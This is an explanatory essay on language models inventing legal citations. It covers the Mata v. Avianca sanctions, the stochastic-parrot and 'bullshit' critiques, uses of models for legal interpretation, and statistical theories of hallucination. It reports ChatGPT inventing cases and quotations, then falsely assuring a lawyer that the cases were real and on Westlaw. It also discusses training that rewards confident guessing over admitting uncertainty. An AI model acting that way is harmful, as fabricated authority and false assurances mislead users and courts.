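# Invented citations and the stochastic-parrot critique of language models in legal work

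## Legal citations, language models and the Mata case

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use them to write and to answer questions. Lawyers and self-represented litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer, use them to draft court papers. The prose usually reads well, but some of it cites cases that do not exist, includes quotations no judge wrote, or credits real decisions with rulings they do not contain. Such output is called hallucination, a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in any source. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two New York lawyers and their firm in June 2023 for relying on decisions that the chatbot ChatGPT had invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that a database kept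 by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, held 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by November 2026.

### What a citation does

In a common-law system such as the American one, courts decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions. A court's holding is the point of law it decided, which later courts may have to follow. A lawyer who argues that a deadline stopped running therefore needs a decision in which a court held as much, even if there is a sensible reason why it should have stopped. Without that authority, the judge has only the lawyer's own opinion, which nobody has to follow. The citation is the reference to the decision. Citations "establish or support the propositions argued", according to a research guide from Boston College. They also identify the court and the date, which helps the reader judge how much an authority should count, according to the Claremont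 Colleges Library.

The format looks cryptic because it comes from print. Most lawyers now read cases on a screen, but, as Loewe, in *Legal Citation*, explains, the citation still works as if the reader were standing in front of a shelf of bound volumes. Here is a real one, which Castel's opinion mentions in a footnote:

*Fishman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.*, 132 F.3d 138, 144 (2d Cir. 1998)

The rules for reading it are in Sprigman and Romig's *The Indigo Book* (2023), a free manual of legal citation.

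| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* | The parties: the first one named on each side, with people reduced to their surnames |
| 132 | The volume |
| F.3d | The reporter, or series of volumes: here the Federal Reporter, Third Series, which prints decisions of the federal courts of appeals |
| 138 | The page on which the decision begins |
| 144 | The exact page that supports the point or contains the quoted words (lawyers call this a pincite) |
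| 2d Cir. | The court: the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, whose holdings bind federal trial courts in New York |
| 1998 | The year of the decision |

Before relying on *Fishman*, a lawyer should check that it exists by opening volume 132 at page 138, or entering the citation in a database, and seeing whether a case of that name appears. The subscription services Westlaw and LexisNexis allow this, as does a free tool on CourtListener, a site run by the non-profit Free Law Project. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a version for developers that checks every citation in a brief at once against more than 18 million on file.

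Someone has to read a cited case to check that it supports the argument, even after confirming that the case exists. *Fishman* shows why. Castel's footnote concerns the time limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights. The Convention dates from May 1999 and *Fishman* from 1998, so the Second Circuit was not interpreting that treaty. Castel dealt with this by citing a 2014 trial-court decision, which in turn cites *Fishman*. A brief that cited *Fishman* alone as a ruling on the Montreal Convention would be wrong, even though any lookup would confirm that the case exists.

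Last, the decision must still be good law. A higher court may have reversed it, or a later decision may have narrowed it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that collects later decisions mentioning a case and flags the unfavourable ones. The Westlaw copy of *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, 2023) has a yellow flag because a federal court in Wyoming "distinguished" it in February 2025, meaning that the court found *Mata* differed from the case before it in some way that mattered. Distinguishing *Mata* does not overturn it, but a careful lawyer would read the Wyoming decision before citing *Mata*.

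### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, often but not always the most probable one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. This procedure is called next-token prediction, and a page of legal argument takes several hundred or a thousand rounds of it.

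The probabilities come from training. The model processes an enormous body of text, and at each step an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that its predictions move closer to the tokens that followed. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then use post-training to make it follow instructions and give some kinds of answer more often than others. ChatGPT is a product built on models that have been through both stages.

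Suppose the text so far reads "*Fishman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.*, 132". A reporter abbreviation is now very likely, and "F.3d" is a strong candidate, since American legal writing is full of strings with that shape. A number follows, then a court and a year in parentheses. The program never opens volume 132. Training leaves the model with the adjusted numbers, not a library it could search, and from those numbers it computes a well-formed reference whether or not the decision exists. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, call the belief that a chatbot resembles Westlaw a "categorical error", since Westlaw is a collection of verified authorities and a chatbot generates plausible text.

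In *ChatGPT, AI Large Language Models, and Law*, a 2024 essay for lawyers, Harry Surden puts the word "understand" in quotation marks when he applies it to models. He argues that they reach their results by statistical approximation and quite likely have nothing comparable to human understanding. But he also stresses that they had become much better at handling legal documents than any earlier system. Researchers still argue about how far this ability differs from keyword matching.

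The account above describes a model used without a document database. Many products now retrieve documents from a database and have the model answer from them, which is called retrieval grounding. The version of ChatGPT that the lawyers in *Mata* consulted in early 2023 could draw only on its training.

### Three kinds of error

Hallucinations in legal work mostly take one of three forms. The *Mata* opinion contains examples of each, many from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a decision that ChatGPT made up and that cites other decisions in support.

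A **fabricated citation** refers to a case, statute or other authority that does not exist, or joins a name to a reference that belongs to something else. *Varghese* cites "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp., 738 F.2d 1153", but the case at that page is *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. This is the easiest error to catch, provided the reader checks the name and the reference together. *Varghese* also cites a "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines" decided by a court of appeals in 2008. The Supreme Court decided the real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, and that case has nothing to do with bankruptcy, the subject for which *Varghese* cites it. A reader who searched by name alone might well have found the real case and assumed the citation was sound.

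A **false quotation** presents words as a quotation from a source that does not contain them. *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is a real 1999 Supreme Court decision about an airline passenger, and *Varghese* gives its name and reference correctly. But the passage *Varghese* quotes from it, on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, is not in the decision. Looking up the citation would not reveal the error, so the reader has to search the decision for the quoted words.

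Such errors have continued since the early chatbots. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a news report from June, describes an American brief with seven quotations that were either missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented them. A law clerk had found other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked the model Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

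The hardest kind to spot is **misrepresented authority**, where a real source is correctly cited for a proposition it does not support. *Varghese* cites *In re Rimstat, Ltd.*, 212 F.3d 1039 (7th Cir. 2000), for a bankruptcy rule, but the real *Rimstat* is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct and does not mention that rule. A glance at its first page would be enough to catch this. When the cited case is on the right subject but the brief overstates its holding, only a careful reading will reveal the problem, and a busy reader may still miss it. Hicks makes the same point about the Free Law Project's own lookup tool, which can establish that a case exists but leaves the reader to check whether it supports the proposition.

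Different forms of citation error often occur together. The entry for *Mata* in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Castel found that only one of the genuine authorities in the lawyers' main filing fully supported the point it was cited for, and another partly supported its point.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

In August 2019, a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The Montreal Convention gives a passenger two years to sue, and Mata sued the airline, Avianca, in February 2022, about five months too late by the dates Restrepo and colleagues give. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case. Mata's lawyers needed a reason why the time limit had been paused, or "tolled". Avianca had been through bankruptcy in the meantime, and a bankruptcy filing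 in the United States automatically halts, or "stays", most proceedings against the debtor, so the bankruptcy might also have tolled the time limit.

Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practised for about thirty years, always in state courts by his own account, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and family members, and he took it for a "super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". The reply asserted that a bankruptcy filing pauses the limitations period, but it was general and cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for authority: "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings", "show me more cases". Each request presupposed that such cases existed, and Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

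*Varghese* was the most elaborate of the results. It had a reference (925 F.3d 1339), a court (the Eleventh Circuit, 2019), a docket number and a panel of three real judges, though one of them sat on a different court of appeals. That page of the Federal Reporter is actually part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a D.C. Circuit decision that begins at page 1291. The docket number belongs to an unrelated case against the Attorney General. When Schwartz later obtained a longer text of *Varghese* for the court, it opened as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had refused to let him board in Bangkok. His bankruptcy changed from one chapter of the bankruptcy code to another without explanation. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish" but allowed that the fake decisions had some surface features of real ones. Those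 features had been enough for Schwartz, who told the court that he "just never thought it could be made up."

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for "flow" and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca replied that it could not find most of the cases the lawyers had cited, and listed seven by name. The lawyers withdrew nothing. The court also searched for the cases without success, and on 11 and 12 April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He asked for more time, saying falsely that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. He attached excerpts of the supposed decisions and said they might be incomplete because of what an unnamed "online database"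 made available. The affidavit did not mention ChatGPT or disclose that Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it.

Schwartz typed "Is Varghese a real case" into ChatGPT and asked whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It had not searched either database, and it produced this answer the same way it had produced the cases, by generating text that plausibly followed the prompt.

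Schwartz gave the court two versions of this exchange. In an affidavit of 25 May, the first document in which anyone admitted that the cases were bogus, he presented the answers as assurances that had misled him. In a declaration of 6 June, he said that he already suspected the truth when he asked and that the answers confirmed his suspicion. He had also sworn that ChatGPT merely supplemented his research, but under questioning at a hearing on 8 June he conceded that it was his research.

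Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to send his ruling to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Castel had to find bad faith because he had raised the matter of sanctions himself, and a court that does so must find something worse than carelessness. Had Avianca asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing, and the test after that would have been whether their conduct was objectively unreasonable. Castel wrote that poor research would only have been unreasonable. He found bad faith in Schwartz's case because Schwartz had strong grounds to think that *Varghese* did not exist and avoided confirming it. If the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders, Castel wrote, the record "would look quite different".

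Restrepo and colleagues also conclude that the lawyers were sanctioned for persisting after the challenge, not for first using ChatGPT. This is right about Schwartz, because every ground that Castel listed against him dates from the April affidavit or later. It is a little too generous to LoDuca. Castel counted the false claim of a vacation and the affidavit against him, but also held that signing the original filing without any inquiry was itself an act of bad faith. Castel did not penalize either man for using AI, and he begins the opinion by saying that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

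That settled who had to pay. The court did not have to explain why a program that writes so fluently produced *Varghese* and then generated assurances that it was real. There are three rival accounts of where the fault lies. The first blames the machine. Critics describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins word forms by probability without reference to meaning, and on this view it does not distinguish real citations from invented ones. The second blames the way developers train and grade models, which can reward a confident guess over an admission that no authority was found; if so, better training should reduce the errors. The third blames the person who files the output unchecked, since a lawyer who signs a brief vouches for every case in it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

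## The stochastic-parrot objection to using language models in law

Critics who blame the machine say ChatGPT was working as it always does when it produced *Varghese*. Their argument comes from linguistics and is older than ChatGPT.

### Form and meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, objected to colleagues who wrote that language models "understand" text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (2020), they argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

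Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or pixels on a screen, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language. They write meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker might use the expression to get across. To understand e is to work back from it to i. Expressions also have conventional meanings, which stay constant across uses, and a second set, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meanings. Even these reach outside language, because it must be possible to test them for truth against some model of the world. A language model in training receives only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of statistics on expressions alone will recover the intents or conventional meanings paired with them.

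Their best-known illustration involves an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. It has never seen a rope or a coconut. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

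How long O can pass as B depends on what A wants to talk about. Small talk goes well, since a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for B's suggestions. O doesn't know what the words refer to, but B used to answer similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. A now needs advice that works with real sticks against a real bear, and O can't give it. GPT-2, a model of the time, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it A's plea for help.

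For lawyers, the catapult episode is more worrying than the bear attack. O's reply about the catapult succeeds because A does all the work of making sense of it. Schwartz asked for cases and got text of the kind that usually follows such a request, the legal equivalent of "Cool idea, great job!" As with O's reply about the bear, the failure became clear when someone needed to use the answer, in this case two weeks after the filing, when Avianca's lawyers tried to find the cases.

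A plainer example is a model trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, without ever seeing what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller agreed that asking this model to execute a new program would be unfair, because the training data left out what the test requires. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the symbols and what they stand for.

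Their argument covers systems trained only to predict strings and exempts those whose training data carries more than form. That exemption matters more now than it did in 2020. The argument still covers a base model trained on text alone, but post-training adds people's ratings of answers, which carry some information about whether an answer served its reader. Developers also train models by running code the models write and scoring the results, which supplies the information about execution that the Java example withholds. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that a current model has only seen form, though this doesn't prove that it understands an indemnity clause. Researchers who examine models' internal workings also dispute how much a model misses even when it is trained on text alone.

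The octopus thought experiment also doesn't directly account for invented cases, because it concerns meaning rather than truth. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker intends with the truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or can lie. Understanding every word of a brief doesn't stop a lawyer from making up a citation, and a machine can copy a genuine one without understanding anything. Telling the two apart requires checking the reference against the page it stands for. A system that has only strings of text can establish only that the reference looks right.

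### Readers supply the meaning

The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). ("Stochastic" means governed by probability.) Much of the paper is about other matters, including the environmental impact of large models and the prejudices in text taken from the web, and it defines the term in one sentence. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". "Haphazardly" understates what the system can do, because a haphazard process would not have produced anything as well formed as *Varghese*.

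"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also explains why people believe a language model's output, and that explanation has held up better. In conversation, each person keeps track of what the other knows and wants, and interprets the words accordingly. People read a stranger's writing in the same way, forming a partial picture of whoever wrote it, and they do this even when a model generated the text. A lawyer who reads in a model's output that the Eleventh Circuit "held" something pictures a court that held it and, perhaps, a researcher who looked it up.

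Bender, Gebru and colleagues take their most telling example from machine translation. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software mistranslated his Arabic Facebook post, "good morning", as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The output was wrong but fluent, and readers who could not check the original took it for what the man had said. The post was only a short phrase, and they expected that models able to seem coherent over longer passages could remove the cues that might otherwise alert a reader.

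They also connect meaning with responsibility. Somebody normally answers for what a text asserts, but a model's text can enter a conversation with nobody accountable for it. They suggest that anyone tempted to credit a well-steered chatbot with intentions ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of its output.

### Indifference to truth

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater put the objection most bluntly, in an article called "ChatGPT is bullshit". They use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar wants the hearer to believe something the liar thinks is false, so a liar has to pay attention to what is true. Someone who makes an honest error was trying to say something true. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true or false. The bullshitter still deceives, as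 Frankfurt explains in a passage quoted on the linguistics blog Language Log, in a post also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." For example, a student who writes confidently about an unread book may get several facts right, but misleads the teacher about what kind of exercise the essay was.

That definition seems to require a deceiver. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an essay on a Springer Nature site, objects that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. Hicks, Humphries and Slater had anticipated this objection. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about one's purpose, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, and they rest their main claim on the soft kind. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to state truths. If it does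 have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text.

That last clause is the weak point. Next-token prediction does not aim at truth, but post-training can reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones, and a developer who does this well makes the output depend on truth to some degree. How far developers have done so is an empirical question for the rival account, which blames training and grading.

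If the three philosophers are right, "hallucination" is a misleading word because it suggests a system that normally perceives the law and occasionally perceives things that aren't there. On their account, the system produces sound and invented citations with the same indifference to truth, so a sound one deserves no more trust until somebody has looked it up. Indifference describes ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was real better than "lie" or "mistake" does. It also comes close to describing LoDuca, who read the filing for flow and looked up none of the cases.

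### Mik's case against relying on legal text from models

Eliza Mik, who teaches law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, used these arguments to warn the legal profession. In *Caveat Lector* (Latin for "reader beware"), Mik (2024) accepts that machine learning is useful for legal research and document analysis, but she opposes relying on the text that language models generate.

She starts from Bender and Koller's premise that models do not understand words, and argues that the problem is worse for legal vocabulary. One can point to an apple, but to grasp "indemnity" a reader needs "liability", "obligation", "risk" and "loss", which in turn depend on the ideas that events have causes and that people answer for what they do. She argues that a model could process thousands of indemnity clauses without ever grasping those underlying ideas. She borrows a distinction between formal competence,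 the command of the statistical regularities of language, and functional competence, the ability to use language to get something done, which is what clients pay lawyers for.

Her next premise is that what a model has absorbed about the law consists of word strings that appeared often enough in the training text to affect its internal numbers, whether or not they were true. A model completes "contracts are" with "enforceable agreements" because many writers have done so. If the training text had been full of claims that contracts require *mens rea*, the guilty mind of criminal law, the model would probably have repeated that. She thinks "memory" is a better word for this than "knowledge". A study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues partly supports her, because the models they tested did better on prominent precedents than on the work of smaller courts, which fewer people write about.

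Some of the claims Mik bases on this premise are out of date. She wrote that models could not reason or cope with novelty, and that a model given the rule "if it rains, then pigs fly" might conclude when it rained that pigs were flying. That conclusion follows logically from the rule. Models now do long and original work in mathematics and programming, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can only replay what they have seen. The narrower point about frequency still holds, because skill at proving theorems does not help a model report what is printed at 925 F.3d 1339.

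Mik also argues that law often has no settled ground truth. She quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who contrasted judging with tennis, where optical equipment can decide whether a serve was in. Some legal questions do have definite answers, such as whether a case exists or when a court decided it. On many others, two eminent judges may reach opposite conclusions from the same sources, so Mik would rather ask whether an answer is legally "feasible" than whether it is correct. A strange reading of a precedent could be a hallucination or an inventive argument. A law professor might be able to tell which, but a self-represented litigant is much less likely to. Software that detects errors by comparing output with known facts can't settle such questions, because there are no known facts to compare the output with.

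This supports Mik's argument about misrepresented authority, because lawyers disagree about what decisions stand for, but weakens it for fabricated citations. Whether *Varghese* exists is a question like the one about the tennis serve, and by her own reasoning such errors are the easiest to detect and measure.

Her remaining premise is that fluent legalese invites trust; she asks, "Who wouldn't trust perfect legalese?" The evidence comes from programming, where Samia Kabir and colleagues had people compare ChatGPT's answers with answers from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers about 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. Good presentation can evidently lead people to prefer a wrong answer. But in about two-thirds of comparisons, participants did not prefer ChatGPT's answer.

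Mik concludes from this that anyone relying on a model's output should verify every sentence. Her advice is better supported than the theory behind it. She grants that a practising lawyer has little reason to care whether models understand anything, as long as the output is good. If the output is sometimes wrong but always sounds right, the lawyer has to check it whether or not the model understands it.

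### What the objection predicts

If the stochastic-parrot critique is right, the plainest consequence for lawyers is that models will keep inventing citations even as developers train larger ones on more text. Mik expects larger models to get better at predicting words but no closer to understanding them. Bender and Koller likewise hold that the amount of text a model is trained on makes no difference to whether it understands language.

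It is hard to work out what would count against this objection. Bender and Koller allow that memorising enough patterns might earn high scores on tests where nobody expects perfection, so a falling error rate would not refute them. The evidence against them would be stronger if models, working without documents, handled obscure cases nearly as well as famous ones, or reliably abstained when no authority existed. A system that only continues text in a likely way should do neither, especially when the prompt assumes, as Schwartz's did, that the cases exist.

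Retrieval grounding should reduce fabricated citations much more than misrepresentations of real authority. A product that fetches real decisions is less likely to invent one, but on the parrot view the model simply continues from the fetched text and understands it no better than any other text. Hicks, Humphries and Slater add that a chatbot may send the database a badly framed query or misinterpret the results. Tests of legal research tools can confirm or rule out the predicted difference between the two kinds of error.

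The critics also expect better prose to make the remaining errors harder to see. Anyone who read *Varghese* closely could tell from its inconsistencies that it was invented, and a stronger model would avoid them. The prediction can hold even as the error rate falls, since readers who have found nothing wrong in fifty citations are apt not to check the fifty-first. However, it does not depend on the theory of meaning, because any well-written and usually accurate work would have the same effect, including a good junior colleague's.

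### Bender's position in 2025 and 2026

Bender has not softened her view as the models have improved. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) discusses the parrot metaphor's short history and its influence on popular and educational debate. In her February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), Bender restates both earlier papers and calls "AI" a marketing term and chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". Her summary of the octopus paper still gives form as the models' only input, without the qualifications needed to describe current training.

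According to the lecture, readers use their knowledge of a language to get from a sentence to its conventional meaning. They then use common sense and context to work out what the speaker has publicly committed to. Anything else that seems to follow takes further reasoning. In Bender's example, someone wondering whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining. The other person says it is, but denies having recommended the umbrella. Lawyers constantly argue about this distinction, because a court's holding is what the court committed itself to, and briefs often cite a case for something that only seems to follow from it.

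Her audience was scholars in the humanities, but legal researchers would also do well to ask a question she recommends for any AI product, which is whether the input contains enough information to produce an accurate output. Schwartz's request to "provide case law in support" did not, because nobody could have told from it whether a supporting case existed.

In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argued against the need for grounding. He drew on the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that people can form concepts without any one particular sense. Bender replies that Agüera y Arcas cannot show that models have inner lives and relationships as people do, and that the comparison dehumanises disabled people. Neither point answers his narrower claim about concepts. The 2020 paper contains a better reply, which is that children learn words by attending to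 the same things as the people around them. Keller could do this by touch, with a teacher, whereas the octopus could not.

### Models as evidence of ordinary meaning

Some judges and scholars want to use models for a different job, finding the ordinary meaning of words, and a system that only repeats patterns of common usage might be well suited to it. American courts often read a contract or statute according to its ordinary meaning, which is what a typical speaker would take the words to mean, and they usually consult dictionaries to find it. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the parties disputed whether a landscaper who set a trampoline into the ground was doing "landscaping". The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit decided the case on another ground, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion agreeing with the result, describing how he had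 put the question to ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Both produced answers that the trampoline could count. Newsom argued that models could be one tool among several for judges because they are trained on huge quantities of everyday writing.

Newsom tried again that September in *United States v. Deleon*, where the issue was whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at them. Dictionaries define the two words but not the combination. He asked each of three models the same question ten times. The answers differed a little in wording but shared a common core, which reassured him because people's answers would vary in the same way.

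Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman make the fuller case for using language models to interpret contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They gave models the agreements from well-known disputes, and argue that courts could use the technique to estimate what the parties meant, measure how ambiguous a term is and fill gaps at low cost. Mik objects that they assume models understand language, but their argument may not need that assumption. If ordinary meaning is a fact about how people use words, a model that has learned the statistical patterns of usage might register that meaning without understanding it.

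Bender and Koller had already rejected the idea behind this. They argue that "meaning is use", a slogan often credited to Wittgenstein, refers to people conveying intents to one another in the world, and that the distribution of words in a body of text only reflects that use. Brandon Waldon and four co-authors raise a more practical difficulty in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025), which is that a chatbot is a commercial product whose answers depend on design decisions as well as on how people talk. In experiments for *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi found that models' interpretive judgments were highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of turning output into an answer.

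Choi's finding is the most damaging of these because it does not depend on any theory of meaning. An instrument whose reading changes with the phrasing of the question is a poor one, whether or not it understands the question. Newsom's thirty answers do not address this problem, since he varied the model and repeated the run but kept the question the same. Surveys of human speakers are also sensitive to phrasing, but a survey researcher can report who answered, while a judge who asks a chatbot cannot say whose usage the reply reflects. If the reply is wrong, opposing counsel cannot expose the error by finding that a cited case does not exist, as Avianca's lawyers did.

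### Lawyers who recombine old texts

Some lawyers answer the parrot objection by saying that joining up pieces of earlier text fairly describes their own work. They assemble contracts from forms and briefs from last year's briefs, with good reason, since wording that courts have already interpreted is safer than untested wording. Bender's 2026 lecture includes a general version of this retort on a slide, "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?", which she follows with definitions of dehumanisation.

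Mik's writing suggests a less indignant reply. Lawyers produce text to advise someone, allocate a risk or win an argument (she makes an exception for documents padded to raise the bill), so a lawyer who copies a clause has chosen it for its effect. That is true of good lawyers, but less obviously true of one who leaves a clause in because it was in the form, and comparing mental processes will not distinguish every human drafter from a machine.

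The stronger reply is that lawyers vouch for what they sign. That is why Castel could hold LoDuca accountable, which a court cannot do to a model. This argument applies the 2021 paper's accountability test to a court filing, but it gives up part of the critics' objection. If the signature is what matters, a lawyer who has read every cited case may file a brief that a model drafted, just as they may file one adapted from a colleague's.

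## The statistical explanation of invented citations

Another account explains invented citations without a theory of meaning. It treats *Varghese* as an ordinary statistical error that training on text makes likely and that later development fails to remove, because models score better on the usual tests by guessing than by answering "I don't know". Adam Kalai of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology have done much to develop this account. If they are right, developers could reduce invention without giving models anything that Bender or Mik would call understanding.

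### Writing a citation field by field

Suppose a model is drafting a brief and has just produced the name of a real but obscure decision of a federal appeals court. It still has to fill in the volume, reporter, page, court and year. Its training text contained millions of other citations, which gave ample evidence of what kind of entry belongs in each field. But this decision's own citation, which links its name to its volume and page, appeared only once. The percentages below are made up for illustration.

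| Field | What fits the form | Chance of a plausible entry | Chance of the right entry, if the earlier ones are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | A number from 1 to 999 | 99% | 5% |
| Reporter | F.3d | 99% | 95% |
| Page | A number, usually below 1,500 | 99% | 2% |
| Court | One of thirteen courts of appeals | 99% | 60% |
| Year | A year that suits the volume | 99% | 90% |
| Whole citation | | 95% | 0.05% |

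The chances for each field multiply, so the model produces a citation that looks right in every field about 95 times in 100, but produces the correct one only about once in 2,000 attempts. For a better-known case, the model might have a 95% chance of getting each field right, but it would still get all five right only 77% of the time. Quotations are more likely to contain errors because they are longer. If each of forty words has a 99% chance of being the one the judge wrote, the whole quotation will be correct about two times in three.

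Some parts of a citation can be predicted from others, which makes an invented citation more convincing. The volumes of the Federal Reporter came out in order, so a model can learn that volume 925 belongs with 2019, and the *Varghese* citation has that detail right. But a case's name doesn't indicate its page number, so nobody could work out from "*Fishman v. Delta Air Lines*" that the case begins on page 138.

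When a language model writes a citation, it may put nearly all the probability on one reporter and then spread it thinly over hundreds of page numbers. The software prints only the number it picks, so a page number picked at 2% looks the same as one picked at 99%.

Chatbots have similarly invented details of an academic reference. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title in the right style, along with a university and a year. All three titles were wrong, and the years given were 2002, 2005 and 2007, although the dissertation dates from 2001.

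### A lower bound on invention

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that the underlying cause of hallucination is that developers train a model to predict text and then use the same probabilities to generate it. They argue that the statistical cause is not the order of writing, in which a model that has already produced a name has to follow it with something, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next word. They allow that the order may still matter in real models, whose computation is limited.

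Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended. But if a program uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this kind, most of them will be false.

In this argument, the rate of invention depends on how often real citations are to cases missing from the training text. If 20% of the citations in a large random sample are to cases that appear in it only once, then by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further citations will be to cases not in the sample. A model trained on that sample must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for unfamiliar cases if it is to predict legal writing well. But the training text does not show which unfamiliar citations are real, and the possible false ones vastly outnumber the real ones. When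 the model generates text, nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to invented citations.

Kalai and Vempala turn this into a theorem about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. In their version for text, statements that a model generates with a certain probability must, on average, turn up about that often in real writing. With n training documents, and with at least 99% probability over the choice of training text, they prove that

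hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The once-seen share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The last two terms are tiny when the training text is huge and there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The proof assumes that every training document is true, that the model writes without a prompt, and that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Errors in the training text would only add to the model's errors.

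This result weakens part of the stochastic-parrot objection. Bender and Koller think language models lack a connection to meaning, but Kalai and Vempala would expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to invent facts if its goal were to predict text accurately. Even a lawyer with a perfect grasp of bankruptcy law would have to make up some cases if they had to cite unfamiliar ones as often as briefs do.

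Kalai and Vempala say that their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, because post-training can reduce it by making a model less well calibrated. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the base model's probabilities matched its success rate well and the post-trained model's did not.

Giving up calibration may not be enough to prevent hallucination, however. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) look for the simplest property that forces a model to hallucinate in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They identify it as innovation, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training text. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since all the training statements are assumed to be true. Conversely, a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Under the basic assumptions, Kalai and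 Vempala's bound weakens as the training text grows, so it leaves open whether enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava prove that it would not, as long as the model still produces unseen statements.

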